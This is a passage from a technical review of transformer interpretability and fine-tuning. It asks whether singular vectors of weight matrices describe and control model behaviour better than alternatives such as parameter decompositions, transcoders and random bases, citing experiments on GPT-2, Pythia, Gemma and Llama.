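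The count of vectors can be misleading because terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −1, the first term alone exceeds the total of 4, even though two others are nearly as large in magnitude. The sparsity measure doesn't have this flaw. It is 0.84 for these terms, which correctly indicates that they are not sparse.

In Pythia, the largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the sparsity. In the toy model, by contrast, the most important features get the largest singular values. Pythia's tokens may have large components along the directions with small singular values, which would make up for the small gain. Also, when a head in the toy model has too few dimensions for its features, several of them share the direction with the smallest singular value. A large term from such a direction in Pythia could therefore come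 from several features.

The sparsity disappeared under the loosest kind of rotation control, which rules out the spectrum as the cause. But the rotated matrix no longer computes the head's attention. A stricter control would keep Ω unchanged and split it into rank-one terms differently. The terms would still sum to the same score, and one could test whether the SVD's terms are sparser than those from other decompositions.

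Even a perfectly sparse result would not show that each singular vector is a feature, because a singular vector halfway between two features that usually occur together would also give one large term. Franco and colleagues did not examine the features of real models directly, and they note that some singular vectors may instead match directions that are overrepresented among the features.

### Removing the signals behind attention

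A large term suggests a cause, and removing the corresponding part of the token tests this. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella start with a head that attends to a given pair of tokens. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the pair if those components had not written to that subspace. They build the subspace from singular vectors of the QK matrix. The method needs one pass of the model to trace the signals behind a prompt.

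Their method chose the components and the subspace separately and approximated the softmax with relative attention, which is linear in the scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found that this brought in spurious components. The improved method, ACC++, treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight, then removes them one at a time, recomputing the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold.

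The resulting traces are much smaller. On the IOI task, the average number of links between components fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the signals passing along these links use a single singular direction. Removing some of these signals from GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma often had a measurable effect on IOI performance, although the residual stream barely changed (its cosine similarity with the original was close to 0.99). This effect is stronger evidence than sparsity because it connects the singular directions to the model's answers. However, ACC++ considers only singular directions, so it's unclear from these results whether another basis would give even smaller traces.

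Franco, Rohr and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from the text that activated it most, then tested whether the description fitted that text better than random text. The fit was statistically significantly better for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Median accuracy on this test was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively, compared with 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders and about 0.5 for guessing. Even many of the signals that pass the test therefore have only a loose description. Franco, Rohr and colleagues regard the descriptions as suggestive.

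Their traces point to a difficulty with controlling behaviour through one direction. In GPT-2, the traces differ clearly depending on whether the prompt names the correct person first or second. Head 9.9 appears in both kinds of trace, but the signals it receives in the two cases have negative cosine similarity. This would be expected if the signal encodes position, as Merullo and colleagues found, with one sign for each name. Amplifying the signal in a fixed direction would then help on half of the prompts and hurt on the other half.

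The multilingual model mGPT uses many of the same heads for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals partly differ between languages, so a direction that works in English may have less effect in French.

### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues trained masks, rather than tracing attention, to find the singular directions that GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They took the SVD of every QK and OV matrix and of both matrices in every MLP, with the bias terms included. They then multiplied each direction's singular value by a mask value m between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, the remaining 1 − m of the direction's contribution comes from a "corrupted" prompt, a similar prompt with a different answer. This keeps the activations within their usual range.

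Training adjusts only the masks and keeps the model's weights fixed. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the original and masked models, which is zero when they agree completely, plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values. Besides IOI, the experiments covered a pronoun task and a greater-than task, in which the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. A direction counts as kept if its mask value exceeds 0.01. Exact match is the share of prompts on which the masked and original models give the same answer.

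| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

On IOI and pronouns, a small share of the directions reproduces most of the model's behaviour. On the greater-than task, the masked model gives a different answer from the full model two times out of three. Any later year is correct, so some of those different answers may still be right, but we can't tell how many without an accuracy score.

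Ahmad and colleagues state that their selected directions have a much lower KL divergence than random directions or those with the largest singular values, although their tables don't include this comparison. The claim is plausible because training chose the directions to minimise KL divergence. For the same reason, the result is little evidence of whether the SVD is the right basis. A direct test would be to train the same kind of mask on a rotated set of directions and compare how many directions each mask has to keep.

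A direction can have a large singular value and a readable word list but be of little use for choosing a pronoun. One direction in head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07, more than twice that of any other gender-related direction listed, and its word list consists of "herself", "Her" and similar words, but its mask value is almost zero. It is about equally active in prompts about men and about women (0.755 and 0.774 on average), so it doesn't help the model choose a pronoun. A direction in head 10.9 with a singular value of 9.15 has a similar word list, but its average activation is −0.27 for men and 0.65 for women, and the mask keeps it in full.

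Ahmad and colleagues also looked inside head 9.6, another mover head, and found that directions in its QK matrix have several functions. The top direction gives the first token of a prompt a score 20 to 25 times as high as any later token. The seventh separates names (average score 3.5) from actions (−4.4). They interpret the 28th, which has the highest mask value of the three, as a signal for important people and objects. That label fits less well, because the word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, which is below the first mention of "Kevin" (5.22) but above the second (2.07).

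### Flipping pronouns

Ahmad and colleagues also used the pronoun task to test behavioural control. For each gender-related singular direction in the OV matrices, they measured the average activation in prompts about men and in prompts about women. They then replaced the activation in each prompt with the average for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They repeated the experiment with the singular values multiplied by up to 20.

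| Amplification | "He" answers that became "she" | "She" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 times | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 times | 100% | 100% |

Without amplification, the swap worked well one way and almost never the other. The perfect control they emphasise therefore depends on amplifying the directions to several times their normal strength. When the directions were amplified 20 times, the wrong pronoun's average score exceeded the right one's by more than 40, whereas in the unmodified model the right pronoun led by only 2.5 to 2.8.

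The unamplified flips from "he" to "she" are evidence that these directions contribute to the answer. The amplified flips are much less informative, because these directions were already known to raise the scores of gendered words, and the change is made directly in the final residual stream, where no later layer can counteract it. Adding enough of any vector that raises "she" relative to "he" would have the same result. Comparing the singular directions with such a vector, such as the average difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt, would show whether they offer anything extra.

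Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to causally relevant subroutines, and that their masks cannot find a useful direction that lies between two singular vectors. They analyse each matrix separately, so they may miss effects that depend on several components, and all their results come from simple tasks in GPT-2 Small. Their masks also do not distinguish directions that cause a behaviour from those that only correlate with it.

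The pronoun experiment measures how often the answer flips and how far apart the pronoun scores are. It does not test selective control, because it does not measure whether other behaviours stay intact. At five or twenty times the normal strength, the model could have lost much of its ability to continue ordinary text.

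## Other ways to decompose weights, compared with singular vectors

Singular vectors are a privileged basis only if they describe a network better than other ways of splitting up its weights. The main alternatives are parameter decomposition methods, which also write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces but don't require their directions to be orthogonal. These methods can use more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and they choose the pieces so that the network needs as few as possible on any one input.

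### Three mechanisms in two dimensions

Suppose a matrix takes three inputs and writes to a two-dimensional space. The first input writes along (1, 0), the second along (1, 1) and the third along (0, 1), so the matrix has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Usually only one input is active at a time.

The SVD returns two pieces. The larger has singular value √3 and writes along (1, 1), and both of its rows are (0.5, 1, 0.5). The smaller has singular value 1 and writes along (1, −1), a direction none of the three mechanisms uses, and its rows are (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0, 0.5). When only the first input is active, the network needs both pieces to produce (1, 0). Deleting the larger piece turns off the second mechanism, but it also changes the output of the first from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and that of the third from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5).

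An overcomplete decomposition could return the three columns as separate pieces. Each input would then need one piece, and deleting a piece would leave the other two mechanisms intact. But infinitely many sets of three pieces add up to this matrix, and the reason to prefer the columns comes from the inputs rather than the matrix alone. If all three inputs were always active together at equal strength, the larger SVD piece would produce the whole output, and the SVD would be the shorter description.

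### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and learns a set of components of the same length. Training minimises three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, then runs the network with only the top k components and penalises any difference from the original output. The simplicity loss penalises the singular values of those k components, which pushes each one towards low rank.

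APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with only small errors. In the compression network of Elhage and colleagues, it found one component for each feature, which the SVD cannot do when there are more features than dimensions.

It was impractical for larger networks, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, someone has to choose k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what a component does. Their method, SPD, uses rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix. Small trained networks predict the causal importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 (the piece can be removed) to 1 (it has to stay). SPD then multiplies each piece by a mask

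m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Training penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original, and it also penalises high importance values.

The random numbers penalise decompositions that only appear to need fewer pieces. In the example above, a decomposition could include an extra piece with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), plus another piece that cancels it so that the sum stays correct. When the first two inputs are both active, the extra piece alone produces the right output, (2, 1), so the decomposition appears to need one piece instead of two. But the masks switch the pieces treated as unimportant back on in random proportions, which usually makes the output wrong and raises the loss.

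### A direct comparison with the SVD

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) compared SPD with the SVD on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model had to find an earlier copy of a marker token and predict the token that followed it. SPD needed one piece in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. It needed 11 in the second value matrix, with about five active at the relevant position, probably because that matrix has to transmit which of 128 tokens to predict.

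The SVD baseline removed singular directions one at a time. Each step compared the smallest remaining direction of each matrix and deleted the one whose removal changed the model's output least, until the change passed a threshold. SPD matched the model's output with fewer pieces than this baseline. The advantage didn't come from having more pieces than dimensions, since no matrix needed more than 11 pieces and the model's residual stream has 16 dimensions.

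The baseline was weak, though, because it always deleted the smallest singular values first, although these can matter, and kept the same directions for every input. It also factorised the query and key matrices separately, and their individual singular vectors are arbitrary. A fairer test would train SPD's masks on the singular directions of the QK and OV matrices. SPD's result was also imperfect, because its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably from the original (a KL divergence of 0.385) even though the final output matched.

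Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active pieces. Two in the first MLP layer responded to parts of Bryant's name and one responded to "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely, while largely leaving unrelated facts alone. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. This is encouraging for selective control, but a decomposition trained on only two sentences can contain a mechanism that the original model doesn't have. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time during training.

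### Decomposing a whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended SPD to a complete, if small, language model. They liken their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to an SVD that allows more pieces than the rank and separates parts of the matrix by their effects downstream, which takes later nonlinearities into account. Its loss has five terms:

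L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

L_stochastic is SPD's random-mask loss, and L_adversarial is the same loss with the numbers r chosen by an optimiser to maximise it. L_importance penalises the importance values, and L_Δ penalises any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

L_frequency discourages pieces that combine unrelated functions. For each piece, it adds s·log₂(1 + s) to the loss, where s is roughly the number of tokens in the batch on which the piece matters. A piece that matters on four tokens adds 9.3, while two pieces that each matter on two tokens add 6.3 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that some pieces did one job when their activation was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. Singular vectors can have the same problem, since the positive and negative directions of one vector often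 produce different word lists.

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 ever mattered and about 205 mattered on a typical token. The matrices have up to 18,432 singular directions in total, so fewer pieces mattered than there are singular directions, although in some individual matrices the number of pieces that mattered may have exceeded the rank. One layer's 768-by-768 query matrix had only 15 pieces that mattered.

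With all the pieces switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important pieces, it was 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore misses a substantial part of what the model learned. An adversary can also find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the output. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 optimisation steps, and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think some of this is acceptable, because an adversary can line up many tiny interference terms that would normally cancel out, but they would like the decomposition to be much more robust.

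Their work on closing brackets gives reason for caution about trained masks in general. To predict ">" after "< u , v", a mask trained without an adversary kept just 14 pieces, which predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks. A mask trained to withstand adversarial masks kept far more. Ahmad and colleagues did not test their masks on singular directions adversarially, so the small shares those masks kept could also leave out much of the computation.

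VPD can also find computations that a head-by-head SVD would split up. In one layer, a query piece and a key piece together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, but removing most other query pieces had little effect.

To test control, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its write direction so that the model would complete the emoticon with "o", making a surprised face, and measured the side effects on other text. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked an easy case, and they did not try the same edit on a singular direction.

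### Tying pieces to activation features

VPD learns mainly from the model's final output, which gives a weak training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) instead trains each matrix's pieces to reproduce that matrix's output. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a sparse autoencoder at the same time. Each autoencoder feature has its own rank-one piece, active only when the feature is. The loss adds the squared error in the matrix's output to the squared error in the reconstructed activations, and a limit keeps an average of 32 pieces active per token.

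ASPD drops the requirement that the pieces add up to the original matrix, so it approximates what the matrix does on typical inputs rather than splitting up the matrix itself. In this respect it resembles a transcoder, a separate network that imitates an MLP layer using sparse features. Cao and colleagues show that transcoders are a special case of their framework.

The test covered one matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four passages that activated one piece of the matrix and one passage that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

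| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD scored at or near chance on the two larger models. Tuning could partly explain this, since Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD's pieces about as coherent as transcoder features in their small model.

Cao and colleagues also deleted the pieces that most affected a chosen activation feature from a separately trained autoencoder. They measured selectivity as the change in that feature divided by the change in all the others, and compared it with the selectivity of deleting random pieces. In Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as selective as random ones, while VPD's were slightly less selective than random. ASPD's score was still only 0.053, so the target feature accounted for a small part of the total change. These tests did not include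 singular vectors, but the same procedure would work on them.

On the IOI task, ASPD and the SVD both identify components in head 8.6 of GPT-2 Small. Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose all 72 of the model's attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 pieces. Deleting one query piece and one key piece from head 8.6 strongly suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues had already found a dominant singular direction in this head using the SVD, which requires no training.

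### Bilinear layers

Spectral methods have a firmer basis in a bilinear layer, a kind of MLP without an elementwise nonlinearity. It reads the input x with two matrices and multiplies the results entry by entry, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), before an output matrix writes the product back. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the fact that the layer's output along any chosen direction is exactly xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. Its eigenvectors vᵢ are orthogonal, and the output is

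xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are also singular vectors, and its singular values are the absolute values of the λᵢ. The eigendecomposition of Q describes the whole layer, unlike the SVD of a single MLP matrix. Rescaling a hidden neuron's input weights, then its output weights to compensate, can rotate the singular vectors of an ordinary MLP matrix but leaves Q unchanged.

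In networks that classify handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors for each digit looked like typical strokes or whole digits. They were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top eigenvector. A handful of them were enough to preserve almost all of the accuracy.

Even here, eigenvectors need not match features. Pearce and colleagues studied a language model feature that promotes positive words when a negation such as "not" meets a negative sentiment. The simplest layer of this kind multiplies a negation feature x₁ by a sentiment feature x₂. Its matrix Q has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5 and eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the output is

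x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

Each eigenvector lies 45° from both features, although the features are orthogonal and the decomposition is exact. The real feature had the same structure, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). Steering along either eigenvector would change negation and sentiment together.

The method also needs a meaningful output direction to start from, which in deeper models usually comes from a sparse autoencoder. For most of the autoencoder features Pearce and colleagues tested, two eigenvectors gave a good approximation, with correlations above 0.75. They expect orthogonality to cause problems when many eigenvectors matter, and suggest decomposing the weights with sparse dictionaries instead. Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the gated layers in current models, but those models would need retraining to use them.

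### Neurons and individual weights

Splitting a matrix by neuron also gives more pieces than the rank, and it requires no training. An MLP output matrix is the sum of one rank-one piece per neuron, each with its own write direction. With 3,072 neurons and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, there are four times as many pieces as the rank. In the example with three mechanisms, this decomposition gives the right answer because each mechanism has its own input. The activation function also privileges the neuron axes.

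Braun and colleagues argue that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that single neurons often have several unrelated roles. A mechanism that uses fifty neurons takes fifty pieces to describe in the neuron basis.

One approach is to train models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether individual weights in such models have a simple role. A language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, which is then checked on new text. By this test, 17–35% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. Most weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models. The improvement also depends on how the models were trained, so it doesn't help anyone examining an existing dense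 model.

### Weighting the SVD by the inputs

The ordinary SVD does not account for how often inputs lie along each direction, but weighting the matrix by input statistics corrects this without learning a new decomposition. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over a sample of inputs (the covariance, if the inputs have mean zero). For any approximation B of a matrix W, the average squared error in the output is the squared Frobenius norm of (W − B)C^½. Truncating the SVD of WC^½, then multiplying by C^−½ to undo the weighting, therefore gives the best approximation of a given rank on that data.

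In the earlier example with singular values of 3 and 1, the average squared input was 0.01 along the first direction and 0.5 along the second. If the two directions are never active together, the weighted singular values are 3 × √0.01 = 0.3 and 1 × √0.5 = 0.71. This reverses the order, so truncation now keeps the direction that contributes more to the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the mean activation and then weight the matrices of attention heads in this way. They do this to measure how much different heads overlap in what they read and write, rather than to find features. They compute a separate random baseline for the weighted comparison because even unrelated heads can look similar when the activations lie mostly along a few directions.

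The left singular vectors of WC^½ are the principal axes of the layer's outputs, so the weighted method is partly an analysis of activations and no longer works without data. It also gives almost no weight to a backdoor trigger that is rare or absent in the sample, and it does not account for whether later layers use the output.

Weighting also doesn't separate mechanisms that share dimensions. If the three inputs in the two-dimensional example are equally common and never active together, weighting doesn't change the singular vectors. If the first is active 98% of the time and the others 1% each, the top write direction comes within 0.6° of the first mechanism. The second write direction must be perpendicular to the top one, so neither matches the mechanism that writes along (1, 1).

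### Cost and repeatability

Learned decompositions take a lot of compute and tuning. VPD was trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model it decomposed. Its network for predicting causal importance had roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as that model. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, including the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversary. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too low, too many pieces stay active.

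The results also depend on the random seed. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with its closest counterpart from another run on the same model, the average cosine was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one pieces it was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, which would make some variation between runs unavoidable.

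Repeating an SVD on the same matrix gives the same singular vectors, except that their signs can flip and vectors with nearly equal singular values can mix. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it isn't evidence that the directions are the right ones for controlling behaviour, since the neuron basis is just as repeatable.

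## Fine-tuning and editing through singular values and vectors

Some fine-tuning methods compute the SVD of each weight matrix and train only part of it. The most restrictive methods adjust only the singular values, while others also train coefficients that link different singular vectors, or use chosen singular directions only as a starting point. Several of these methods improve a model by training very few parameters, and their inventors tend to attribute this to the singular basis. That explanation holds only if an arbitrary basis of the same size would have done worse.

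### Training only the singular values

Sun, Cetin and Tang (2025), in *Transformer-Squared*, keep all the singular vectors fixed and learn one multiplier zᵢ for each singular value. The tuned matrix is

W′ = z₁σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + z₂σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + zᵣσᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Singular value fine-tuning (SVF) trains one multiplier for each singular value of a weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix therefore needs 4,096 multipliers, whereas a rank-16 LoRA needs 131,072 parameters. Across the attention and MLP layers of Llama 3 8B, SVF trains 0.58 million parameters, and the LoRA used for comparison trains 35 million.

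The trade-off is that SVF cannot rotate the singular vectors. Starting from the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it can only reach matrices with rows (p, q) and (q, p), so it can never learn to amplify the first input more than the second. The same change in a multiplier also has a greater effect on larger singular values. Raising both multipliers by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the singular value of 3 but only 0.1 to the singular value of 1.

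Sun, Cetin and Tang train the multipliers with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for drifting far from the model's original predictions. The table gives accuracy on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP-Pro) and science questions (ARC-Easy).

| Model | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.9% | 64.7% | 88.6% |
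| with LoRA | 77.2% | 67.7% | 89.0% |
| with SVF | 79.2% | 66.7% | 89.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% | 49.5% | 81.7% |
| with LoRA | 44.7% | 51.5% | 81.2% |
| with SVF | 49.7% | 51.5% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.3% | 80.8% | 89.1% |
| with LoRA | 77.3% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| with SVF | 88.3% | 80.8% | 88.5% |

The LoRAs in this table learned by imitating written solutions, so they differ from SVF in their training objective as well as in what they train. An ablation on the attention layers of Llama 3 8B tested both methods under both objectives. With reinforcement learning, SVF scored 76.2% on GSM8K and LoRA scored 57.9%. With imitation, LoRA scored 77.2% and SVF scored 60.5%, well below the untrained model. The better method therefore depended on the objective, and LoRA's best score was slightly higher than SVF's.

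Multipliers trained on different tasks can be mixed at run time. The most successful version uses ten solved examples of a new task to search for weights αₖ. The model then answers with the multipliers z′ = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃, where each zₖ is the full list of multipliers for one training task. This raised Llama 3 8B's score from 24.5% to 25.5% on competition maths, from 61.0% to 63.0% on the programming test HumanEval, and from 80.6% to 82.6% on harder science questions. The HumanEval gain is about three of its 164 problems. Sun, Cetin and Tang also tried several search settings and report the one that scored best on the test questions, so some of these gains may be luck.

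Sun, Cetin and Tang found that Llama's multipliers also work to some extent in Mistral. Copied over in order, they raised Mistral's HumanEval score from 43.3% to 45.1% but lowered its score on competition maths from 13.0% to 12.0%. Shuffled copies did worse on every task. They take this as a sign that the ordering of the singular values is meaningful. But nothing connects the fifth singular vector of a Llama matrix to the fifth one of a Mistral matrix, so the transfer is very unlikely to depend on the meaning of individual directions. A general pattern, such as higher multipliers for the larger singular values, could explain the results, because copying the multipliers in order would preserve it and shuffling them would destroy it.

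Two methods related to SVF also train singular values. In *SVFit*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2024) train only the top singular values, arguing that the top 10% or even 1% make up over 99% of the sum of them all. That is far from true of the larger models that Sun, Cetin and Tang measured. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the top 256 singular values of a matrix make up less than half of the sum on average, and less than a fifth in the MLP layers. The main SVFit experiments don't test the idea, because they train 768 singular values per matrix, which is all of them in the smaller models. Still, SVFit matched LoRA on six language tasks with the classifier RoBERTa-base (an average of 85.1 against 85.2) while training 18,000 parameters instead of 300,000, not counting the final classification layer, which both methods train in full.

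In *VectorFit*, Hegde, Kaur and Tiwari (2025) train the singular values (which they call the "singular vector") together with the biases, the fixed vectors that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix. Part of the result comes from the biases, which have nothing to do with the singular basis. When they tuned a vision transformer to classify aerial images, singular values alone reached 92.2%, adding the biases raised this to 94.4%, and LoRA scored 95.8%.

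### Adding links between singular vectors

Lingam, Tejaswi and colleagues (2024), in *SVFT*, allow a matrix to connect singular vectors that the SVD does not pair. They add

ΔW = UMVᵀ = Σ mᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ

where M is a matrix with a few trainable entries and zeros elsewhere. The entry mᵢⱼ makes the layer write along uᵢ in response to input along vⱼ. If only the diagonal entries are trainable, SVFT changes the singular values and nothing else, much like SVF. The other versions also train entries close to the diagonal, entries chosen at random, or entries for which uᵢ and vⱼ point in similar directions.

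Lingam and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on 40,000 maths problems with worked solutions. The diagonal version trained 0.19 million parameters and scored 40.3% on GSM8K. The random version trained 6.35 million and scored 50.0%. LoRA scored 43.1% with 26 million trained parameters, and training the whole model scored 52.7%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the random version scored 15.6% and LoRA scored 15.5%.

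The choice of entries made little difference. With 6.4 million trained parameters, choosing entries at random gave 50.0% on GSM8K, choosing them by similarity gave 49.7%, and using a band around the diagonal gave 47.8%. Nearly all the randomly chosen entries link an input direction to an output direction that the SVD pairs with a different input direction. The extra accuracy therefore didn't depend on keeping each uᵢ paired with its vᵢ, the pairing that distinguishes the singular components from other combinations of the same vectors.

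Lingam and colleagues also prove that UMVᵀ can equal any matrix if every entry of M is free. The proof requires only that U and V be orthogonal, so it also holds for random orthogonal matrices. The choice of basis can therefore matter only because M is sparse.

*SVFT: Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Singular Vectors* argues that SVFT benefits from good pretrained weights because its directions come from those weights. On Pythia-2.8B, SVFT's score was 8.1 points higher with the checkpoint at 143,000 training steps than with the one at 39,000, and LoRA's was 7.7 points higher. The two gains differ by only 0.4 points, and LoRA improved more relative to its starting score.

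### Starting LoRA from the top or the tail

An ordinary LoRA adds a product BA to the frozen matrix, with A random and B zero at the start. PiSSA, a variant from 2024, starts from the top r singular directions instead:

B = UᵣΣᵣ^½, A = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ

PiSSA, from 2024, initialises the LoRA matrices A and B from the first r singular directions of a weight matrix. It subtracts their product from the frozen matrix, so the model initially behaves as before. MiLoRA, also from 2024, does the same with the last r directions. In both methods, training can then move A and B anywhere.

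In tests by Sun, Wei and colleagues, PiSSA averaged 84.4 on the six language tasks with RoBERTa-base, below LoRA's 85.2, and 88.2 with RoBERTa-large, above LoRA's 87.8. Its lead was larger on eight image datasets, where a small vision transformer scored 84.2% with PiSSA and 77.6% with LoRA. Training stopped after ten passes over the data, so PiSSA may simply have learned faster.

Results like these aren't evidence about individual singular vectors. For any rotation R, the factors BR and RᵀA have the same product as B and A, so PiSSA starts from the subspace of the top r directions rather than any particular basis for it. The same is true of *LoRA-XS* (2024), which freezes the top r singular vectors on both sides and trains a small r × r matrix between them, and of *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), which fixes B to the bottom r singular vectors and trains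 A. SVF and the diagonal version of SVFT do depend on the individual directions, because they have one number per direction and would change if the directions were rotated among themselves.

### Would a random basis do as well?

A direct test would replace U and V in SVFT with random orthogonal matrices and train the same entries of M. SVF has no exact equivalent, because W isn't diagonal in a random basis and so has no separate components to rescale. The closest is the SVFT test with a diagonal M. The main comparisons for SVF, SVFit and VectorFit are with other fine-tuning methods. For SVFT, Lingam and colleagues vary only the pattern of trainable entries in M and keep the singular vectors in every version.

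The closest baseline to SVFT is *VeRA* (2023), which also combines fixed directions with a few trained scales. It adds Λ_bBΛ_dA, where A and B are frozen random matrices shared by all layers, and Λ_b and Λ_d are trained diagonal matrices. The table compares it with diagonal SVFT.

| Model and test | Trained by VeRA | VeRA | Trained by SVFT | Diagonal SVFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, GSM8K | 0.63M | 36.8% | 0.19M | 40.3% |
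| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 0.43M | 71.1% | 0.43M | 73.5% |
| Gemma-7B, MATH | 0.43M | 27.0% | 0.43M | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.98M | 63.8% | 0.48M | 69.2% |
| Vision transformer, food photographs | 0.06M | 75.97% | 0.05M | 75.95% |
| Vision transformer, aerial images | 0.06M | 72.4% | 0.05M | 72.0% |

The singular directions have a clear lead on GSM8K and none on the images. That lead may not come from the basis, because VeRA's random matrices also aren't orthogonal, have limited rank, and are shared across all layers. Lingam and colleagues say this sharing can limit VeRA's performance in models like Llama 3, whose matrices differ in size. The ablations in *VeRA* vary the trained scales and the sharing of the random matrices, so they don't test whether the basis explains the lead. Scaling random directions still achieves most of the performance in the table, so a good result with few parameters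 is not by itself a sign of a privileged basis.

IA³, an older method, rescales a network's ordinary coordinates by learning a multiplier for each coordinate of the keys, values and MLP activations. In Llama 3 8B it has about half a million trainable numbers, close to SVF's 0.58 million. Sun, Cetin and Tang measured similar scores for IA³ and SVF, respectively 78.0% and 79.2% on GSM8K, 67.7% and 66.7% on programming, and 89.1% and 89.6% on science questions. Rescaling singular directions had no large advantage over rescaling ordinary coordinates, although the two methods act at different places in the network.

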